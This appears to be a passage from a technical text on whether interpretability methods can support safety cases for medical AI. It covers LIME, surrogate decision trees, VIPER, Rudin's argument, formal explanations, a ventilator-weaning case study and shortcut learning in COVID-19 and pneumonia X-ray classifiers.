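Heat maps and concept vectors each describe part of what a network computes. A surrogate imitates the network, so an engineer could examine the surrogate to draw conclusions about the network. The engineer could also deploy the surrogate instead of the network, or train an interpretable model directly on the data. Each of these three proposals needs different evidence.

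### Fitting a simple model around one scan

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the best-known local surrogate. For an image, LIME greys out random patches of similar pixels to make its altered copies, then fits a linear model g to the network's outputs f on them. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy z and the original image, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight π falls as that distance grows. LIME also limits the number of patches that g may use, so a person can read the result.

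Take the toy classifier from earlier, whose output is 2m + c, capped at 1, for marker brightness m and cloudiness c. On the scan with m = 1 and c = 0.5, LIME has four possible copies to work with:

| Copy | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 1 |
| Cloudiness erased | 1 |
| Marker erased | 0.5 |
| Both erased | 0 |

If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives the marker a coefficient of 0.75 and cloudiness 0.25, which are also their Shapley values. If each erased patch halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are 0.67 and 0.17. As σ shrinks further, they approach 0.5 and 0, the falls in output when the engineer erases each patch alone. The choice of σ therefore determines what LIME's coefficients measure, so a safety case would have to state σ.

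LIME can find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation for one message gave large weights to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

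LIME cannot reveal some faults. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro". No patch explains that output because the tone covers the whole picture, and a scanner's grain would cause the same problem on an X-ray. A linear model may also fit poorly even near the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well it fits the sampled copies. They consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists random sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

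### Copying the network into a tree

To build a global surrogate, the engineer runs many inputs through the network, records its outputs, and trains a decision tree to predict them. Because the network can label any number of generated inputs, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) produces extra examples where they are needed to train the tree. Its trees imitated the original models better than a standard algorithm's trees did at every size compared. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) describes using such trees for debugging, such as checking whether a model depends on prejudiced features. A tree that tested single pixels would be unreadable, so the X-ray company would build its tree from measurements such as the cloudiness of each lung and the presence of a marker.

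Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same output. For numerical outputs, researchers use the average squared difference instead. The result depends on the inputs they choose, because a surrogate can do well on ordinary cases and badly elsewhere. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) measures fidelity both on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space, which tests the entire decision boundary, and on test data, which shows how well the surrogate imitates the original on ordinary cases.

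A surrogate can also match a model's outputs (external fidelity) without matching its reasons (internal fidelity), as *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out. High external fidelity can follow from accuracy alone. If a tree and a network each classify 99% of scans correctly, they must agree on at least 98% of them, even if they use none of the same features.

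### What 98% agreement leaves open

In this invented example, the company compares its network with a tree on 10,000 scans, 500 of which show pneumonia. The two models agree on 9,800 scans, so the fidelity is 98%. The network makes 20 hazardous errors, meaning pneumonias that it fails to flag. The tree flags all 500 pneumonias, so all 20 hazardous errors are among the 200 disagreements, and an assessor who studies only the tree will see none of them.

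If disagreements were unrelated to errors, the tree would be expected to disagree with only 2% of the network's 20 errors, or fewer than one. There is reason to expect more, because a tree of limited size gains the most agreement by copying the network's common behaviour and loses little by ignoring rare exceptions. When a network is usually right, its errors are among those exceptions.

The company can still derive a weak guarantee from the tree. The network misses at most as many pneumonias as the tree misses, plus those on which the two disagree. If the assessor knows only the overall fidelity, all 200 disagreements could be pneumonias. Even if the tree caught every pneumonia, the company could then guarantee only that the network catches 300 of the 500, or 60%, when the safety requirement is 90%.

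Measuring fidelity only on the scans that show pneumonia would tighten the guarantee. If the two models disagree on 20 of those 500 scans, the network must catch at least 96% of the pneumonias. But the company has to know which scans show pneumonia to do this, and if it knows that, it can count the network's misses directly without the tree.

A tree would be more useful for a claim about untested scans, such as "the output never depends on the marker". The assessor can confirm this for the tree by checking that no branch mentions the marker. But for the network, the tree shows only that most of its outputs on the scans compared can be predicted without using the marker. A mathematical proof about the surrogate has the same limitation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) notes that guarantees computed on a surrogate do not necessarily hold for the original model.

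### Putting the tree into service

If the company deploys the tree itself, fidelity no longer matters for safety, because the safety case is then about the tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) takes this approach with control policies, which choose an action in each situation. Its algorithm, VIPER, extracts a tree from a trained network so that a solver can check it mathematically.

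VIPER weights each state by the difference in expected reward between the best and worst actions there, rather than simply maximising agreement with the network, because a policy can agree in most states and still perform badly. The VIPER paper illustrates this with an imaginary corridor, where an exit near the left end gives the full reward and the right end gives slightly less. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the exit but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on the weighted data.

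The researchers tested the method on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. But the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Either adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed the problem. For each version, the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, given the model's rules and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed from others.

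This is stronger evidence than any surrogate can provide about a network, but the method has limits. The tree for the full Atari version of Pong needed 769 nodes and used measurements such as the ball's position and speed instead of the raw picture. The researchers had no mathematical model of that game, so they could check only whether small changes to the measurements would alter the tree's action. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against 4,189 for the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. A tree for X-rays would still need something to turn pixels into measurements, probably another network.

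Engineers can also replace just part of a network. In a language model the size of GPT-2, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces selected attention heads, the components that move information between words, with short programs. It then verifies the small circuit that closes quotation marks over a stated set of 1,280 prompts, but does not attempt to verify the whole model. The paper distinguishes this direct verification from checking an external description of a circuit.

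### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should train interpretable models from the start. The argument has five main premises:

1. An explanation of a black box cannot match it everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and would not need the black box.
2. People cannot trust an explanation that is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users do not know which.
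3. An explanation can match the model's outputs while using different features.
4. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows saliency maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".
5. Interpretable models can usually be as accurate as black boxes, so avoiding black boxes costs little.

Rudin's example for the third premise is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The linear model cannot show whether COMPAS uses race itself or only these correlated features.

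The second premise is too strong as a general rule for safety cases. Someone who wants to know whether one marker affects one output does not need an explanation of everything else the network does. The premise applies more clearly to a tree meant to stand in for the whole network, as in the 98% example.

Most of the dispute is about accuracy. Rudin cites a model with three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, interpretable models performed as well as black-box models with explanations. On data about New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more by using interpretable models to find and correct faults in the data.

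Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. For a finite dataset, many models may be almost equally accurate. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that a large and varied set probably contains at least one interpretable model. An interpretable model is therefore worth searching for, but may not exist for a given task.

These three examples use tables of meaningful features, while a chest X-ray is a grid of pixels. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular species of bird. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they came from, but a neural network still computes the similarities, so a person can follow only the last step. Interpretable models also sometimes perform worse. The concept bottleneck models described earlier matched an ordinary network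 on knee X-rays but made more errors on birds, and VIPER's tree for the running robot lost about 4% of the score.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build and that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. She also allows that some high-stakes task might require a black box, though she had not encountered one. One of her policy proposals would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The X-ray company could report these figures in its safety case, so that the assessor could see how much accuracy it gained by choosing a neural network.

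Critics of interpretable models reply that a model with a simple form can still be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can be expected to understand a linear model's prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar objection to VIPER's larger trees, which a solver can check but people cannot work through by hand. Even a very small model can mislead. The model in the earlier suppressor example was just x₁ − x₂, and a reader could easily have taken x₂ for a sign of disease. Rudin's proposal removes the doubt about faithfulness, but the company would still have to show that the features are appropriate and the reviewers competent.

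### Proving which features are enough

Formal explanations avoid Rudin's first premise because each is a proven, limited statement about one output rather than an imitation of the whole model. Let x be an input, and let R be a region of inputs around it. A set of features S is sufficient if every input in R that matches x on S receives the same output as x. The set is minimal if removing any feature breaks this guarantee. Researchers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation.

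Suppose the toy classifier flags a scan when its output is at least 0.5, a particular scan has m = 1 and c = 0.6, and R contains every combination of m and c between 0 and 1. If m stays at 1, the output is 1 for any c, so the marker alone is sufficient. If c stays at 0.6, the output is at least 0.6 for any m, so cloudiness alone is also sufficient. If both features can vary, m = c = 0 gives an output of 0, and the classifier no longer flags the scan. The scan therefore has two abductive explanations, {marker} and {cloudiness}.

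This matters for a safety case because an algorithm normally returns only one explanation. If it frees the marker first, it returns {cloudiness}. The proof is correct, but the same classifier would flag a healthy scan with a marker. *Slice and Explain* (2026) notes that an input may have several explanations. An assessor who wants to rule out a shortcut needs all of them, or a proof about the marker itself.

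João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues developed much of this approach. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) lists work on decision trees, rule-based models, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks with binary values. Ordinary neural networks were harder. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) reports that earlier work had handled only very simple ones, such as a network with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that distinguished two handwritten digits.

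VeriX handles larger networks by restricting R to inputs in which no pixel changes by more than a chosen amount, ε. It goes through the pixels from least to most sensitive. For each one, it uses a verifier, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists, to check whether changing this pixel together with those already marked irrelevant could change the output. If not, VeriX marks the pixel irrelevant too. If so, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample serves as a counterfactual explanation.

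On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, VeriX took about three minutes per image and returned an average of 181 pixels, for changes of up to 5%. Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, which likewise returns supposedly sufficient parts of an image, but without proof. They replaced the rest of each image with other pictures 1,000 times, and only 37 of 100 explanations for digits remained sufficient every time.

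### How far the proofs reach

The computation is hard in principle as well as in practice. The underlying verification problem is NP-complete (*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, 2025), so no known method solves every case efficiently, and a verifier may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. The method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) labels a pixel "unknown" when this happens.

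Their largest network has 17.2 million parameters and 230,000 activations. It comes from earlier work on training networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. For handwritten digits, an explanation took about 74 minutes, averaged over three images, and contained 457 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had found a counterexample for 207 of these, and the status of the other 249 or so was unknown. Boumazouza and colleagues explained a smaller but more complex network for colour photographs, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their main procedure took about 32 minutes per image, and they could prove only between a quarter and a half of the pixels irrelevant, depending on the configuration.

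At 74 minutes each, explanations for 300 scans would take more than 15 days on one machine. A 224 × 224 X-ray also has 64 times as many pixels as a digit image. If an explanation covers more than half of the image, a reviewer learns little from it about what the network relies on.

The proof covers only the region R around one input. In the toy example, if ε is 0.1, m lies between 0.9 and 1 and c between 0.5 and 0.7. The output is then always 1, so both features count as irrelevant and the explanation is empty, although erasing the marker would halve the output of a slightly less cloudy scan. The missing marker at hospital C is a large change to a few pixels, which a small ε excludes. A larger ε includes such changes but makes the proof harder.

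The guarantee also requires the pixels in the explanation to stay unchanged. Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Based on their 5% explanations, they suggest that modest changes in brightness, for example from the weather, will not compromise taxiing. But a change in the weather would also affect the pixels in the explanation, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

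Another limit is that many formal methods consider whichever change of output is easiest to cause, even if it is harmless. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that a network could most easily mistake for "no passing", while the dangerous mistake would be "60 kph". The paper's method, ViTaX, lets the engineer choose the dangerous class. It ranks pixels by how strongly they affect that mistake, then finds a set of pixels for which it can prove that changes of up to ε will not cause the mistake if the other pixels stay the same.

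The X-ray company could likewise use a verifier to check for the hazard it already suspects. For each scan, the verifier would hold every pixel outside the corner fixed, let the corner pixels take any brightness, and check whether the classification can change. This takes one query per scan instead of one per pixel, though the verifier might still run out of time. A proof that the classification can't change would cover every possible marker in that corner of that scan, including markers that no hospital has used yet. It would not cover other scans, or shortcuts elsewhere in the image.

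## What does a safety case built with explanations look like?

A safety case has to combine several kinds of evidence in one argument. Jia and colleagues give the most complete published example that includes explanations, in their case study of a neural network that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a mechanical ventilator. McDermid and colleagues' comparison of two ventilator networks comes from the same York group.

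A ventilator pushes air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. Removing the tube is called extubation. If doctors remove it too early, the patient may be unable to breathe unaided and need it put back, sometimes urgently. Leaving it in too long causes needless discomfort and prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same network, cites research in which up to 25% of patients needed the tube again, and associates both errors with higher death rates.

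The safety requirement that follows from these hazards is "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". It contains no numbers, so an assessor can't tell how many early removals would be tolerable or how many hours of delay would count as late.

### The argument in outline

Every hour, the network reads 25 features of a patient, such as heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means that the patient should stay on the ventilator. Jia and colleagues set out their argument in GSN. In words, the tree runs as follows:

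- The network meets the timely-extubation requirement.
  - The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant. *(Undeveloped)*
  - The choice of algorithm considers the trade-off between performance and explainability.
    - The network outperforms intrinsically explainable methods. *Evidence: a table of AUC scores.*
  - Training reflects the safety requirement. *(Partly developed)*
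    - The choice of trained model respects the requirement. *Evidence: influence functions.*
  - Verification and validation show that the network meets the requirement.
    - The software passes technical validation. *(Undeveloped)*
    - The network performs well. *Evidence: the same AUC table.*
    - The network passes clinical validation.
      - It is robust. *(Partly developed)* *Evidence: counterfactuals for one patient, and reasons for choosing the method.*
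      - It has a valid clinical association. *Evidence: a feature ranking, and reasons for choosing the method.*

Jia and colleagues call this a partial argument. They say the evidence is not enough for deployment and that clinical trials will often also be needed. They concede that the field has no agreed way to measure which explanation method is best, and that clinicians still have to judge whether the model's behaviour is justified.

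The tree's main branches follow the phases of development, so neither early removal nor late removal has a branch of its own, a consequence the paper does not discuss. An assessor who wants to know how often the network would recommend taking the tube out too soon has to look in the AUC table. The table doesn't show this, because AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds and does not separate the two errors.

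### Choosing the patients and the model

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Jia, Kaul and colleagues describe how they selected the patients:

| Requirement added | Admissions remaining |
|---|---|
| Invasive ventilation | 8,860 |
| Adult, discharged alive | 7,328 |
| Usable values for all 25 features | 2,685 |
| At least 8 hours of ventilation, and no return of the tube within 48 hours | 2,299 |

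Only about a quarter of the admissions remained, mainly because many records lacked a value for at least one feature. To support the premise that the inputs are representative, the safety case therefore needs to argue that patients with complete records resemble the others. That argument would belong under the undeveloped goal about data.

The last row, which matters more for safety, removed 249 patients whose extubation had failed. An earlier row had removed everyone who died in hospital. The researchers excluded deaths because they may have nothing to do with the ventilator, and failed extubations because they may be bad examples to learn from. But they did this before splitting the data, so the 231 test patients in the 2021 paper include nobody who needed the tube back within 48 hours. The test cannot show whether the network would have kept such patients on the ventilator.

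Late removal raises a different problem, because a network that copied clinicians' delays exactly would get a perfect score. The network learned from the times at which clinicians had removed tubes, and Jia, Kaul and colleagues name delays in assessing readiness as a common cause of late removal.

For the choice of algorithm, Jia and colleagues report an AUC of 0.923 for the network, 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. This means the network would correctly rank a pair of records, one from each class, about 92% of the time, and logistic regression about 83%. They say that logistic regression would be the right choice if interpretability mattered more, and they want the safety case to record the reasons for the decision. Rudin asks for something similar from organisations that deploy black boxes.

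The gap may be smaller than it looks. In the 2021 paper, each of the five rival models has an AUC within one percentage point of its recall, while the network has an AUC of 0.94 and a recall of 86%. This could happen if the researchers computed the rivals' AUC from yes-or-no outputs instead of probabilities, because AUC then equals the average recall over the two classes. That usually lowers the AUC, so it would exaggerate the network's advantage. On accuracy, the network scored 86%, logistic regression 82% and a random forest 87%. An assessor should ask how the team calculated the later figures, since the whole case for accepting a black box depends on them.

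### Influence functions and the failed extubations

An influence function estimates how a model's error on one test case would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Researchers could find this out by retraining the model without each example in turn, but that takes too long on a large dataset. The approximation is

influence of z on the test case = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive influence means giving z more weight in training would increase the loss on the test case.

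For example, a model might have a single weight, which it uses as its prediction for every case. The training values are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error, so training sets the weight to their average, 3. H is 1, and the gradient for each value is 3 minus that value. For a test value of 2, the gradient is 1. The training value 6 has a gradient of −3 and an influence of +3, so it moves the prediction away from the test value. The training value 1 has an influence of −2, so it moves the prediction closer to the test value.

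Jia and colleagues used influence functions to decide whether patients with failed extubations belonged in the training data. They trained one network without these patients and another with them, and accuracy changed only slightly. They then randomly picked a test case on which the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples for that case came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential examples from such patients, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers left these patients out and used the analysis as evidence that the choice of model respects the safety requirement.

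One test case is too few for this decision. If the two networks are almost equally accurate, as the paper's figures suggest, there must be nearly as many cases that only the second network gets right as cases that only the first does. An influence analysis of one of those cases might well have shown that the failed extubations were helpful. Three harmful examples out of 15 is not a striking number either. If these patients supplied a tenth of the training records, which is roughly their share of the patients, a random sample of 15 records would include three or more of theirs about 18% of the time.

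The clinical reason for the decision is stronger than the explanation. If a doctor removed a tube too early, the record labels an unready patient as ready, and a network shouldn't learn from that label. But the team could instead have kept these patients and labelled the hour of the failed removal "not ready", which would have given the network examples of the patients it most needs to recognise.

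### A ranking that matches the checklist

Jia and colleagues define valid clinical association as evidence that the system's output is associated with the targeted condition in the intended population. They support it with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares an input with a reference input. DeepLIFT divides the change in each neuron's output by the change in its input, whereas a gradient-based method would use the slope at a single point. The toy X-ray classifier outputs 2m + c, capped at 1. The sum rises from 0 to 2.5 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.4. The marker scores 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 and cloudiness scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as with Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT therefore avoids the plain gradient's scores of zero, which is one reason the team gives for choosing it.

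The five features with the highest average importance across the dataset were the patient's level of sedation, the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode, the peak pressure as the patient breathes in, and PEEP, the pressure the ventilator maintains between breaths. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The researchers consulted clinicians and compared the ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators, which includes being "cooperative and pain free", the oxygen fraction and PEEP. The researchers prefer rankings to extracted rules because clinicians can more easily agree on which factors matter than on a rule for combining them.

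The ranking supports a narrower claim than the one in the tree because it concerns only the link between the inputs and the output. Clinical association, as defined, concerns the link between the output and the patient's condition, and the AUC table is closer to being evidence for that.

As with any baseline, the choice of reference input affects the ranking. Jia, Kaul and colleagues set every feature in the reference input to its lowest value in the dataset, so a feature at that value always scores zero. They point out that one patient's spontaneous breathing rate scored zero because the patient took no breaths unaided, and they accept that the feature may matter in other cases. The most deeply sedated patient likewise scores zero for sedation. If the data code one gender as 0, everyone of that gender scores zero for gender, however the network uses it.

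Averaging can also hide a large effect on a small group of patients. Suppose age adds 0.2 to the output for one patient in ten and nothing for the rest. Its average score would be only 0.02, so age would look unimportant even though it might be keeping some older patients on the ventilator. Jia, Kaul and colleagues take the near-zero scores to show that the model does not rely on sensitive attributes, but an average cannot show this for every group of patients.

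Neither paper discusses the hardest problem, which is that a network could score well by detecting that doctors have already decided to take a patient off the ventilator. Clinicians control the sedation, oxygen fraction, ventilator mode and PEEP, and they adjust all four when they begin that process. The shortcut would stop working once doctors waited for the network's advice before changing the settings. The ranking wouldn't reveal whether a network used this shortcut or recognised recovery, since the same features would be at the top in both cases. A clinician would approve the ranking either way because it matches the checklist. To separate the two, the team could test the network only on hours before anyone had changed the settings.

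### Counterfactuals as evidence of robustness

For robustness, Jia and colleagues want to show that the network does not rely too heavily on any single feature. They used DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a method that searches for several different altered inputs, each close to the original, that receive the opposite output. Their example is a 78-year-old woman whom the network would keep on the ventilator, with an output of 0.93. DiCE found three counterfactuals:

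| | Patient | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Oxygen supplied | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | 124 | 108 | 118 | 124 |
| Other features changed | – | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total features changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
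| Network's output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Each counterfactual changes at least five features, which the researchers take as a sign that the network is robust for this patient. They concede that one patient cannot establish robustness for the network as a whole, and they leave the goal only partly developed. They recommend calculating a robustness score from the distance between inputs and counterfactuals over many patients. Such a score would account for the size of each change, but the case study reports only the number of features changed.

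That number probably overstates how much has to change. When Jia, Kaul and colleagues restored the blood oxygen pressure in the second counterfactual to 124, the output moved only from 0.168 to 0.169, so changing the oxygen pressure had contributed almost nothing. All the counterfactuals include the completed breathing trial, the new ventilator mode and the lower PEEP. Those three changes may be enough, or even one of them. The team could find out by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the network.

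Finding a counterfactual also shows only that the output can change at that distance from the patient. The safety argument depends on the output staying the same at every shorter distance, which only a verifier of the kind described in the previous section could prove. A large distance isn't always good, either. A patient who completes a breathing trial may well be ready to come off the ventilator, and the network's output should reflect this. A network that answered "stay on the ventilator" for every patient would appear perfectly robust because it would have no counterfactuals.

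The table may also have a fault that the paper does not mention. In the first and third counterfactuals, the network rates the patient ready for extubation while she is still receiving 100% oxygen. Doctors normally expect a patient to manage on far less oxygen before they remove the tube. In the first counterfactual, her blood oxygen pressure has also fallen to 108, which is low for someone breathing pure oxygen. If such patients exist, the network would recommend the early removal that the safety case is meant to prevent. If they don't, perhaps because nobody so ill could complete a breathing trial, then the counterfactual is not plausible and the count of five is based on a patient who does not occur in practice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes this as a general weakness, because counterfactuals and SHAP scores both depend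 on how a model behaves on inputs unlike real data. It proposes that explanations come with a card stating what they mathematically guarantee.

The counterfactuals are more useful here for finding a fault than for supporting the robustness goal. An engineer could investigate the oxygen problem by searching the records for patients on 100% oxygen and counting how often the network rates them as ready.

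### Later work on clinical safety cases

The ventilator study is still a standard reference. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine learning in practice, uses it as its healthcare example of explanations in safety cases. Later projects have changed the role explanations play.

Two of the York researchers, Jia and Habli, also worked on a safety assessment that relies on counting dangerous decisions. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. It defines four hazardous scenarios, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure little or no fluid and none of these drugs. Human clinicians made one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269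 points in the records. The original system recommended one at 20,079 points, and a version retrained with penalties for such decisions did so at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

Festor and colleagues used SHAP only to study which patient characteristics were associated with unsafe decisions by the human clinicians. Their evidence about the system itself is a count for each hazard, which the ventilator argument lacks. The counts also have limits, because medicine has no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure and some clinicians may have had good reasons that the records omit. The researchers call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

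*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* stays closer to the ventilator study. It assigns explanations to five checkpoints in the safety process of England's health service, from identifying hazards to monitoring after deployment. In its simulated example, a SHAP analysis shows that a sepsis warning system gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records the hazard that the system may miss patients with unusual symptoms, then retrains the model. New SHAP and LIME results go into the safety case as evidence that the model's reasoning has improved. The paper treats such evidence as "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. That caution matters most for the new results, because the team would have to count how many of the previously missed patients the model now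 catches, and a better-balanced ranking does not show this.

In *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, some members of the York group (Jia, McDermid, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) have since argued that many explanations reflect what machine-learning researchers consider a good explanation rather than what clinicians want.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) treats inconsistent or unclear explanations as hazards in themselves. It proposes showing clinicians a score for how well different explanation methods agree, so that a low score prompts a closer look. On 40 images of skin lesions, the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients had an average overlap of only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match.

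In Hagiwara and colleagues' example, a network confidently labels an unusual mole as melanoma, and an overlap of 0.363 prompts the clinician to review the case. But this overlap is well above the average for the test images. Since the paper counts anything up to 0.4 as low agreement, the warning would appear on nearly every image, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. Disagreement between the methods also does not necessarily mean that the diagnosis is doubtful. Before relying on the overlap in a safety case, developers would have to show that the network makes more mistakes when the overlap is low.

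## What have explanations revealed and missed in medical imaging?

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used saliency maps and generated images to examine such networks and concluded that they relied mostly on shortcuts. The study is among the strongest examples of explanations exposing a fault in medical models, although much of its evidence came from other tests.

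### How the COVID-19 classifiers failed

The usual training data combined one source of positive X-rays with another source of negative ones, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from published papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from an American hospital. They designed a second dataset to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. They then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs:

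| Training data | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and published images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the first network lost almost half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. This test revealed a serious problem without any explanation method. Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals.

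To find the cause, the researchers drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources of the COVID-positive and COVID-negative images.

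The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn negative X-rays into realistic positive ones, and vice versa. One part of a GAN alters images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed the markers and the shading at the borders. Unlike a heat map, these images show which property changed. But a GAN learns how two sets of images differ, which may not be what a classifier uses. The researchers therefore ran the generated images through their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class.

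The researchers measured the effect of single features by changing them by hand. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-negative X-ray and a positive one. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%, and swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network must have relied on other features there too. The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which sat higher in the frame on positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, its probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%.

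The researchers used the maps to choose what to swap, and the swaps tested the network's output directly. Without the swaps, the maps would have been much weaker evidence. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, conspicuous marks received high scores even when the network had not learned to use them as a shortcut.

### A pneumonia network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had found a similar fault two years earlier, mainly by manipulating the training data (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

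A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower at each training site separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, because recognising the hospital does not help to rank patients within it. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the two sites combined.

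Other differences between the hospitals could also explain the drop in Indiana. The researchers therefore assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each site, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. They varied only how the cases were divided between the sites:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
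| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

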